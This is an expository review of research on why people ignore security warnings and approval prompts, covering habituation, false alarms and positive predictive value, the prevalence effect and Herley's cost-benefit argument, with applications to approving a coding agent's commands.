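A designer can force people to look at the part of a warning that matters instead of changing the whole warning. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues call the elements that do this "attractors". One of theirs made users swipe the mouse across the key text before the risky button would work, and another made them retype the text. A third revealed the text letter by letter over four seconds. These obstacles appeared only when the user moved towards the risky option, so the safe option was always one click away. For comparison, the team also tried printing the text in yellow on black.

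The researchers first tested the attractors on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to need a plug-in from Microsoft, but for some participants the installation window listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". The best attractors reduced the share of people who took the less safe option by up to half.

Next, the researchers had people dismiss the same pop-up many times and then changed the key text to an instruction they needed to follow. People with the best attractors were two to three times as likely to notice the change at once. But everyone in this experiment had seen many pop-ups, so it could not show how much harm the repetition had done. For *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues therefore varied the number of pop-ups that came before the change. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of that experiment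 with the original software. The table shows how many people followed the new instruction the first time it appeared, in groups of roughly 90 to 115:

| Pop-ups before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Both teams found that repeating the plain pop-up cut the rate at which people noticed the new instruction by about half or more. Swiping seemed to resist habituation completely in 2014, as did retyping, but in 2019 the rate for swiping fell from 55% to 37%, which is unlikely to be chance. After 20 pop-ups, people who had to swipe were still more than twice as likely to notice the new instruction as people who saw the plain version. Their median time on the last pop-up before the change was 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds for the plain version.

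The rates are low even in the top row, where people had seen only one earlier pop-up. In 2019, 72% of those with the plain version missed the instruction at that stage, so a long run of repetition cannot be the main reason they missed it. One exposure is not quite a clean baseline, though, since the brain's response has already dropped by the second exposure. The set-up also encouraged mistakes, because the pop-up had "Yes" and "No" buttons but "No" did not work until the instruction to press it appeared. People had therefore learned that only one answer was possible, which is not true of an agent's approval prompt.

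Busse and colleagues then ran a larger version with 1,236 people, in which "No" worked from the start. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents each time they opened a message signed by the University of Bonn, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they opened one with an unknown signer. They made the wrong choice 12 to 14 percentage points less often than people who had no bonus to lose. So people can partly make up for habituation when they have something at stake, even if the brain's response is automatic.

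In the same experiment, people who began with 20 harmless pop-ups made the wrong choice 16 points more often than those who began with one. Swiping removed almost all of this difference. But the people who began with 20 also saw fewer dangerous messages during the rest of the test, so the rarity of danger may have caused some of the errors that the researchers attributed to repetition.

An attractor works only if the designer knows which text matters. For a coding agent, that would usually be the command. Swiping across `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` might well have drawn someone's eye to the last item, but it would not help a user who doesn't know what `~/` means.

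### How habituation spreads to other messages

Software companies try to make their messages look consistent, so a serious warning often resembles a trivial notification. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who are used to trivial notifications pay less attention to a serious warning they have never seen before.

In one experiment, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into animated and photographic ones, with ten seconds for each picture. After each answer, a small box showed the person's score until they clicked "continue". After one of the pictures, a security warning appeared instead of the box, apparently set off by the website the picture came from. Half of the participants saw the warning after their first picture, before any score boxes, and the rest saw it after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 boxes.

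People who had dismissed the boxes paid less attention to the warning, judging by their mouse movements and response times, and they were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the score box. To check whether tiredness explained the results, Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Tired people would have reacted more slowly to the duck after 15 pictures than after one, and the researchers concluded that tiredness was not the explanation.

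This experiment resembles approving an agent's actions more closely than the brain scans do, because the one risky request followed a run of harmless ones. If an agent uses the same box to request permission to list a folder and to delete one, people may already be habituated to the box when they see their first deletion request. Changing the box only for dangerous actions should help, but the software would first have to recognise which actions are dangerous.

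Some evidence of this spread outside the laboratory comes from a 2010 field study by Böhme and Köpsell, cited by Busse and colleagues. In that study, users of an online anonymity tool were more likely to agree to a consent request if it looked like a typical licence agreement.

It is less clear whether habituation spreads from one setting to another. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that it can be specific to the context where it developed. If so, a developer who barely reads the prompts in a coding tool might still read one from a banking app. But Vance and colleagues mention a study by Amer and others in which people habituated to an error message in one context were also habituated to an identical-looking one in another.

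### Prompts that interrupt

In the pop-up experiments by Bravo-Lillo, Busse and their colleagues, the participants' only task was to deal with the pop-ups. Busse and colleagues count this as a limitation, because in practice people deal with security messages while trying to do something else. Distraction can make a warning fail the first time it appears, before anyone has become used to it.

One remedy is a prompt that people can leave unanswered. *"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* tests a quieter way to ask whether a website may send notifications, a request most people block or ignore. The test used data from more than 40 million users and 100 million prompts. Chrome showed the quieter version selectively, based partly on a list of websites known for interrupting people. Users took up to 30% fewer unnecessary actions on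 the prompts, while the rate of granting permission changed by less than 5%. Chrome could use a quieter prompt because a web page still works while the request is unanswered. An agent that needs approval for its next command has to wait, so the task stops if its user overlooks the prompt.

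## How do false alarms change the way people respond?

Habituation can weaken attention to a warning even if every earlier one was true. False alarms add a separate problem by giving people a reason to disbelieve the next alarm. When danger is rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

How often an alarm is true depends on the base rate of danger, *b*, and on two properties of the detector. The detection rate, *h*, is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that do. Among *N* cases there will be *Nbh* true alarms and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false ones. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so *N* cancels out:

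PPV = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of the dangerous actions and 99% of the harmless ones. It flags 99 dangerous actions, but also 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are true, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 9%, so a person who checks every alarm will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven.

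People use "false-alarm rate" both for the share of harmless actions that set off an alarm, which describes the detector, and for the share of alarms that are false, which describes what users experience. In this example, the first is 1% and the second is 91%.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars. Engineers had built sensitive collision detectors with low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that most of the alarms would still be false.

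Per-action approval is the extreme case because a prompt appears for every action, dangerous or not. Both *h* and *f* are therefore 1, and the formula reduces to PPV = *b*. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then only one prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous action.

### Choosing the threshold

Many detectors give each case a score and sound the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous cases but also flags more of the harmless ones. The table shows what this would do to the 99% detector, assuming that the scores of harmless and dangerous actions follow two bell curves of equal width. The numbers are averages per 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous:

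| Threshold | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 37 | 71% |
| Middle | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Low | 0.1 | 5,900 | 2% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one prevents about one more miss but adds about 4,900 false alarms. The high threshold looks much better here only because the detector is so good and the danger is not extremely rare. If one action in 100,000 were dangerous, the PPV at the high threshold would also be about 2%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) likewise note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that real detectors often have a low PPV, even when they are very sensitive and their thresholds are very strict.

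Designers of safety equipment usually choose a low alarm threshold because a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm seems merely annoying. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "fail-safe approach" and attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to it. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that in air traffic control centres that handle planes between airports, 62% of alerts about conflicts between aircraft and 91% of warnings about planes flying too low were nuisances. Hospitals have similar problems with their patient monitors.

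### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how people respond to false alarms in a series of experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Volunteers were warned three times over three minutes that an electric shock was coming, and in some experiments they could act to protect themselves at any time before it was due. Breznitz measured how a false alarm affected people's fear and protective behaviour the next time they were threatened. Researchers now call distrust learned from false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

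False alarms can make people respond more slowly before anyone ignores an alarm outright. Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings with different positive predictive values (PPVs), meaning the share of alarms that are true. Later researchers cite their experiment as evidence that false alarms slow people down. A slower response may just mean that the person is checking whether the alarm is true, which is sensible if there is time.

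Outside the laboratory, people sometimes stop responding altogether. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* mentions a study in which shop staff responded to only 18% of 4,000 alarms from the security gates, and another in which up to 93% of such alarms were false. Three fishermen drowned off Scotland in April 2016 when their boat flooded. According to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*, the crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them.

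### Answering some alarms and not others

When alarms are unreliable, most people answer some and ignore others. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were true, these subjects would answer about a quarter of them. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

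Matching sounds like a reasonable compromise, but it is a poor strategy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Take 100 alarms, 25 of them true. Someone who answers 25 at random will on average pick 6.25 true ones and 18.75 false ones, and ignore the other 18.75 true ones:

| Strategy | False alarms answered | True alarms ignored | Cost if each mistake costs 1 | Cost if ignoring a true alarm costs 10 |
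|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Answer none | 0 | 25 | 25 | 250 |
| Answer 25 at random | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 206.25 |

When the two mistakes are equally serious, ignoring every alarm leads to 25 mistakes and matching leads to 37.5. When ignoring a true alarm is ten times as serious as answering a false one, the best strategy is to answer every alarm, and matching does nearly three times as much harm. Matching never does better than the better of these two strategies, however the mistakes are weighted. Answering a share *q* of the alarms at random does *q* times the harm of answering all plus (1 − *q*) times the harm of answering none, and this weighted average is never lower than the smaller of the two.

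The best strategy therefore depends on the PPV and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ignoring a true alarm does *k* times as much harm as answering a false one, a person should answer every alarm when the PPV is above 1/(1 + *k*) and none when it is below. The cut-off is about 9% when *k* = 10 and about 1% when *k* = 100, so an alarm that is nearly always false can still be worth answering if ignoring a true one would do enough harm.

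Answering only some alarms can be reasonable, though. The calculation assumes that people choose at random which alarms to answer, but they may have other information. Someone who correctly picks out the 25 real alarms in 100 makes no mistakes, yet has the same response rate as someone who picks 25 at random. So a response rate that matches the PPV does not by itself show that people are behaving badly. Answering occasionally also lets people find out whether the alarm has improved, which someone who ignores it completely may never learn.

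Matching may also suit situations where a missed opportunity remains available. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe matching as a tendency that lowers people's total reward in ordinary choice experiments, and examine what happens when rewards persist and accumulate. An animal that feeds mostly at the richer of two patches has reason to visit the other now and then if food builds up there. Similarly, if a leaking pipe sets off an alarm every hour until someone repairs it, a person who checks one alarm in four will still find the leak the same day. Approving an agent's request to delete a folder without checking it is different, because the folder may be gone before the next prompt appears.

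### What people do when the alarm is silent

An alarm also affects people when it doesn't sound, since they may take its silence to mean that all is well. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, therefore distinguishes compliance from reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert.

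Ideally, people's compliance with alarms would depend only on how often the alarms are correct, and their reliance on silence would depend only on how often actions that raise no alarm are safe. Users of the 99% detector should doubt its alarms. But it stays silent on 98,902 of the 100,000 actions, and only one of those is dangerous, so they should trust its silence almost completely.

But people don't seem to keep compliance and reliance fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported an experiment in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published it in a journal the next year. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials.

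One group had no alarm to help with the gauge, and another had one that was always right. The third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded in a safe trial but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

False alarms clearly reduced compliance. After a true alarm, students took 1.69 seconds to report the failure if their alarm was prone to false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds if it was perfect and 0.37 seconds if it was prone to misses. Misses did not make students doubt the alarm when it sounded. Students with the false-alarm-prone system were also worse at telling failures from safe trials than students with no alarm.

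To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at how well students steered in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. Students whose alarm often missed failures steered poorly, presumably because they had to keep checking the gauge. Students with false alarms didn't need to check while their alarm was silent, because it never missed a failure. Yet they steered at least as badly, and worse than students with a perfect alarm.

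Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. False alarms are easy to notice, so people may conclude that the whole system is unreliable and stop distinguishing its alarms from its silences. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the noise may have disrupted the steering. Or students may have been checking the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. Only the first explanation would mean that people had come to distrust the silences as well as the alarms, and groups of eight are too small to show which is right. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a detector with many false alarms will at least leave people free to concentrate on something else.

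### Is there a minimum reliability?

In that experiment, people did worse with an alarm that was right 60% of the time than with no alarm. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an imperfect alarm or similar aid must be before it helps. According to *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

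The evidence for this 70% figure is weak, though designers sometimes treat it as a rule. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point.

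The 70% refers to reliability, which here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including harmless cases in which it correctly stays silent, not the share of alarms that are true. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a detector that never sounds is 99.9% reliable and the detector whose alarms are false 91% of the time is 99% reliable, so both are well above 70%.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool passed their 65% threshold if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but failed if they counted none. Using PPV would avoid this problem, but they found no reliable link between an aid's PPV and how much it helped. In one visual search experiment they included, the aid improved performance considerably even though only 23% of its alerts were true.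 The research therefore doesn't establish a minimum standard for alarms about rare dangers.

### When false alarms do little harm

The best evidence against a universal cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records from around the time of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late, and their planes were no more likely to come too close together. Controllers had often started to act before the alert sounded.

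That last finding probably explains a good deal. Controllers watch the same radar that the alert system uses, so they can check an alert at a glance and don't depend on alerts to notice conflicts. A false alert may also concern two planes that are near each other, which a controller would want to watch anyway. However, five facilities are few for such a comparison, and because more than half of the alerts were true, the controllers' experience is weak evidence about detectors whose alarms are false nine times out of ten.

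In some experiments, more false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, while in others compliance was about the same at different false-alarm rates. In the 2026 study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. The paper also mentions an experiment in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

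Many of these people could check a warning by looking at the road or the radar themselves. An agent's user often can't check so easily, and users who disbelieve a warning are more likely to approve the action if checking is slow or impossible.

### Missing what is rare

People also overlook rare dangers when there is no alarm to distrust. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for a target in cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, a difference known as the prevalence effect.

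Older vigilance research had found something similar for brief signals that people could miss by looking away. In Wolfe's task, however, the picture stayed on the screen until the searcher answered, as an approval prompt does.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study how people's responses change when targets become rare. People needed much more evidence before they reported a target (their criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from everything else (their sensitivity) showed no reliable change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

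The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of an AI agent get rough feedback of the same kind whenever a command they approved runs and nothing bad happens.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening workload over nine months. Cancers remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the second round was a test, so prevalence was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue,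 however, that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients.

Detection may get much worse when targets are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These percentages are for each kind of item, not for illegal items as a whole. Dangerous commands also come in many kinds, and a user may see a given kind only once.

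Not every experiment finds more misses when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. A 2003 study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues found no effect on accuracy, but its accuracy measure reflected sensitivity, not the criterion. The team's 2008 reanalysis found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, consistent with a shift in criterion.

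Some misses in quick searches happen because people press the wrong key by accident. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects and got almost the same result as Wolfe, with misses rising from 10% to 31% as targets became rarer. But when people could press a key to correct their previous answer, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people had seen the tool just after answering "no". Their searches took less than three seconds on average, so the finding may not apply to slower work such as reading X-rays. It does fit the case of the Cursor user who accepted a deletion by a slip of the finger and would have benefited from a few seconds to undo it.

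Other misses come from inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches with common and rare targets, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. This may be compatible with the evidence for a shift in criterion, since one person may miss a target because they are daydreaming and another because they are reluctant to report it.

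The prevalence effect may account for some of the mistakes that Busse and colleagues attribute to repetition in their larger pop-up experiment. Repetition and rarity also occur together for an agent's user, because a longer run of harmless prompts is stronger evidence that danger is rare.

Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also led to more false alarms.

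A newer approach is to mix test cases with known answers among the real ones and tell people how they did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that this reduced misses when people searched for a letter T among Ls. When there were two possible targets, people improved more on whichever appeared more often among the test cases. A coding tool that planted fake deletion requests might therefore help users catch deletions more than it helps them notice a command that sends their passwords to a stranger.

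## Is ignoring warnings a reasonable choice?

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2009) argued that many users who reject security advice are behaving rationally, because following it would cost them more than the attacks do. Explanations based on habituation, distrust and the prevalence effect, by contrast, make ignoring a warning look like a mistake.

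### Comparing the effort with the harm

Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in time, but only the few who would otherwise have fallen victim gain anything. For the average user, following it is worthwhile only if

C < p × s × H

where C is the time the advice takes per year, p is the chance of falling victim in a year, s is the share of that risk the advice removes, and H is the victim's own loss. (Herley combines p × s into a single term, Δp.)

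Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average user then loses six minutes a year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would save time overall only if following it took less than 0.98 seconds a day.

Herley's main example is phishing. Security experts told users to spot fake websites by reading web addresses carefully. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up, the average loss per user is 2.22 minutes a year, or 0.36 seconds a day. Herley gives 0.36 seconds as the most time users should spend each day following advice that halves the risk. This is a mistake, because 0.36 seconds is the limit for advice that removes the risk entirely. The limit for advice that halves it is 0.18 seconds.

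Reading web addresses to avoid phishing would take users more time than it saves. At a minute a day, they would spend 365 minutes a year to save at most 2.22, which is 164 times as much time as they lose to phishing. Herley valued an hour at twice the US minimum wage and counted 180 million American adults online. On those figures, reading addresses would cost $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the time victims lose.

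Counting stolen money hardly changes the result. Herley estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which a minimum-wage worker earned in under three minutes. Most victims lost less than that because banks usually refunded stolen money, and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if they reported the loss within two days.

The case for heeding certificate warnings was the weakest of all. Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a single user from harm, so p was about zero and no effort was worthwhile. This was probably too strong, since Chrome's designers later mentioned the Syrians who saw certificate warnings during an alleged attack on Facebook users. A warning can also prevent harm by deterring attackers, even if every warning users see is a false alarm. According to Herley, phishing sites almost never used certificates, because attackers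 preferred to go without one rather than risk setting off the warning. If everybody clicked through, attackers would have less reason to avoid the warning and p would rise, so each user can safely ignore it partly because other users heed it.

Most of Herley's figures concern standing advice, which takes time every day whether or not there is any danger, whereas a warning takes time only when it appears. For a single warning, C is the time it takes to check and p is the chance that it is true, its positive predictive value. If a check takes 30 seconds and always averts a 10-hour loss when the warning is true, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in 1,200 is true. So it can be reasonable to read a warning about an attack and still reject a daily chore meant to prevent the same attack.

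### A limited budget with many spenders

People receive a lot of advice at once. Herley counted 51 security tips on one US government website, each leading to at least a page of text. People might have time to follow any one of them, but nobody has time to follow them all.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large organisations about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and, as they saw them, to the organisation. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain limit, the "compliance budget", after which compliance falls off. They think managers should treat it like a financial budget, using it where compliance matters most. On this view, an employee may ignore a rule that takes ten seconds because of all the other rules that came before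 it.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company. All of the interviewees knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. But when an official procedure took too long or was impossible to follow, some devised their own, less secure alternative. This is good evidence of reasoned neglect, because people have to notice a rule before they can work around it. The interviewees were volunteers, though, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did.

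Other people may stop complying without calculating whether it is worth the effort. *Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* (Parker, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 300 American employees in which fatigue was most likely when security requirements interfered with people's main work. The researchers attribute this to exhaustion, and say that many of those who disengaged had previously complied. Rest would help an exhausted employee but not one who has decided that a rule isn't worth the trouble, though the two may behave in the same way.

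Many parties also draw on the same person's limited attention. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argue that every false alarm or unnecessary question harms everyone else who needs that attention. Economists call such harm to third parties a negative externality. Herley similarly compares the problem to villagers overgrazing a common pasture.

Suppose someone can examine 20 prompts a day, and ten programs show them two each, so every prompt gets examined. Then one program starts showing 22, which brings the total to 40, and the person examines half of them at random. On average, that program now gets 11 of its prompts examined instead of two, while each of the other nine gets one instead of two. The designer who added the prompts has gained attention for that program entirely at the expense of the others.

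Böhme and Grossklags discuss a Pigovian tax, which would charge designers for the attention they use, much as a pollution tax charges factories for the damage they do. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) proposes such a tax for digital platforms in general. Overuse of attention may be a milder problem for a coding agent that asks hundreds of questions in a session. Most of the attention it uses would otherwise go to its own later questions, so its maker has more reason to limit them than the owner of a single website does.

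The example assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention, which is only roughly true. People in the experiment by Busse and colleagues made fewer mistakes when they had money to lose, so they evidently had some attention in reserve.

### Objections and replies

The inequality leaves out harm to other people. An employee who clicks through a warning may expose thousands of customers' records and lose nothing personally. Herley could reply that this explains the neglect, since users have little reason to spend time preventing losses that somebody else bears. Counting everyone's losses doesn't always change the answer either, because the $60 million for phishing was the total, whoever paid. But at work the total can be far larger than the employee's share. In that case the argument shows only that neglect is in the employee's interest, and the employer has to make checking easier or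 give the employee a reason to care. Busse and colleagues describe an experiment by Brustoloni and others that gave people such a reason by telling them that others could read their answers to email warnings. Combined with warnings tailored to the situation, this resisted habituation, though auditing the answers took a lot of extra work.

Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem for Herley's argument. He replies that security experts exaggerate by talking about the worst case. A phishing victim loses about 270 times as much as the average user (1/0.0037), and Herley thinks users sensibly respond to the average. But all the time limits above assume that a victim loses 10 hours. If the victim lost 1,000 hours of irreplaceable work, the limit for phishing would rise from 0.36 seconds a day to 36 seconds. People also have good reason to pay more than the average loss to avoid one they could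 never recover from, which is why they buy insurance.

Herley's best answer is that attention to a remote disaster comes at the expense of likelier ones, and that for really rare attacks it may be impossible to design advice that is worth following. That is a reason to look for protection that doesn't depend on attention, such as automatic backups, which reduce H. Where no such protection exists and the loss would be permanent, the objection seems right.­­

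Users also don't know the probabilities. Demjaha, Parkin and Pym note in *The boundedly rational employee* that employees have limited resources for working out which security choice is best. Herley argues that experts don't know the probabilities either, because nobody has good data on how often most attacks succeed, whereas users at least know from experience that ignoring advice rarely hurts them. But experience is a poor guide to rare events. If one ignored warning in 1,000 leads to disaster, about 90% of people who ignore 100 warnings will see nothing go wrong (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), just as if there were no risk.

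*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested what people do when they know the odds. Participants had a simulated bank account containing up to $5 of real money. The researchers told them the chance that a "hacker" would empty it (1%, 20% or 50%) and offered them login codes by text message, which would remove either 50% or 90% of the risk. The researchers judged each choice by comparing the value of the time the codes took with the money the codes could be expected to save. By this measure, 48% of the 125 people who finished the first round chose correctly, as did 58% of the 107 who finished a second, compared with about 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random.

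Herley's argument can still hold despite this result, because it requires only that ignoring warnings usually turns out better, not that users work this out. But the argument then justifies users' behavior without explaining it. Someone who ignores warnings for no particular reason may be right to do so for years, but will also have no reason to stop when the danger increases.

Browser data raise a different problem for Herley's argument, because people heeded most kinds of security warning more often than not, which is surprising if heeding them wastes time. Herley's side can fairly reply that people weighing effort against benefit would ignore only some warnings, and people did bypass the reliable malware warnings much less often than certificate warnings. It is harder to explain why Chrome's redesign made people heed far more certificate warnings, since the danger had not changed and the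 extra click needed to bypass a warning takes only about a second. Perhaps people took the hidden link as the browser's advice not to proceed, which is sensible for someone who can't judge the danger unaided.

### Telling a choice from a reflex

Someone who has decided not to read a prompt will click as quickly as someone who no longer notices it, and both will miss a change in the text. The experiments that put a new instruction into a familiar pop-up therefore show that people had stopped reading, but not why they had stopped.

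A better test is to change something that people can notice without reading the prompt:

| Change | If neglect is reasoned | If neglect is habitual |
|---|---|---|
| People learn that the stakes have risen, but the prompt looks the same | They read more | They may carry on as before |
| The prompt looks different, but the stakes are the same | They have little reason to read more | Their attention partly recovers |
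| People have a long break from prompts | Little changes | Their attention partly recovers |

The second row needs careful interpretation because a reasonable person might take a new design as a sign that something important has changed. This assumption should wear off once the design has changed several times for no reason.

The app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues fits the explanation that people ignore warnings out of habit, since new designs and breaks both seemed to help even though the stakes stayed the same.

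The bonus in Busse and colleagues' experiment helped, which is evidence that participants were reasoning, since the bonus changed the stakes. Repetition did harm, so reasoning and habituation were probably both at work. The best-fitting statistical model did not include an interaction between the bonus and repetition, which suggests that the bonus helped about as much after 20 harmless messages as after one.

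Most people who opened any dangerous messages opened the first one they received, right after the series of harmless ones. They may have been acting on a reflex that lasted until the first surprise, but people who were careless throughout would also have opened the first dangerous message.

Redmiles and colleagues report that people made better decisions when the risk was higher. In the first round, 63% chose correctly at the highest risk and 33% at the lowest. But the codes were always worthwhile at the highest risk and never at the lowest, so 63% of people must have turned them on at the highest risk and 67% at the lowest. The difference in correct choices could therefore simply reflect a general liking for the codes. A regression in the same paper did find that people were more likely to use the codes when the stated risk was higher, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages. In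 the second round, the same calculation gives 75% at the highest risk and 54% at the lowest, which is more convincing evidence that people weighed the risk.

People's first decision was still the best predictor of their second, explaining about 35% of the variation. That may reflect inertia or unchanged preferences. Because turning on a login code is a single decision, this experiment is better evidence about reasoning than about habituation.

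A deliberate choice to ignore warnings can also become a habit. A developer may sensibly decide that an agent's requests to run tests aren't worth reading, and a week later be accepting them without thinking. This does no harm until the agent starts working on a live database, when the original decision no longer makes sense but the developer keeps accepting requests without reading them.

### What to change in each case

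If people have good reasons to ignore a warning, the designer has to make following it worth their effort. Herley recommends finding out how many people each attack harms, aiming advice at those most at risk, dropping outdated advice, and ranking the rest by importance. Telling people about the danger helps only if they have underestimated it. Frightening them with the worst case may make them spend more time than the risk justifies or distrust the next piece of advice.

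If habituation is the problem, the designer can vary how a prompt looks, leave longer gaps between prompts, or make people interact with the important text. Giving people better reasons to read the prompt will help less if they no longer notice what they are accepting.

Both accounts favour fewer prompts. NIST, the US standards institute, also recommends limiting the number of security decisions people have to make, along with making the right action simple and designing for consistent decisions. The advice on consistency could backfire if designers take it to mean that serious prompts should look like routine ones, because habituation spreads between prompts that look alike.

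The two accounts conflict over designs that force people to pay attention. In Busse and colleagues' replication, people who had to swipe across the text took about 2.7 seconds longer over each pop-up than people who could click. After 20 pop-ups, swiping raised the share who noticed the new instruction by 22 percentage points. If that gain lasted and one pop-up in 1,000 mattered, users would spend an extra 45 minutes swiping for each pop-up that mattered, or about 3.4 hours for each additional one they noticed. That time is worthwhile if noticing the pop-up saves a week's work, but not if it saves a file that takes five minutes to restore.

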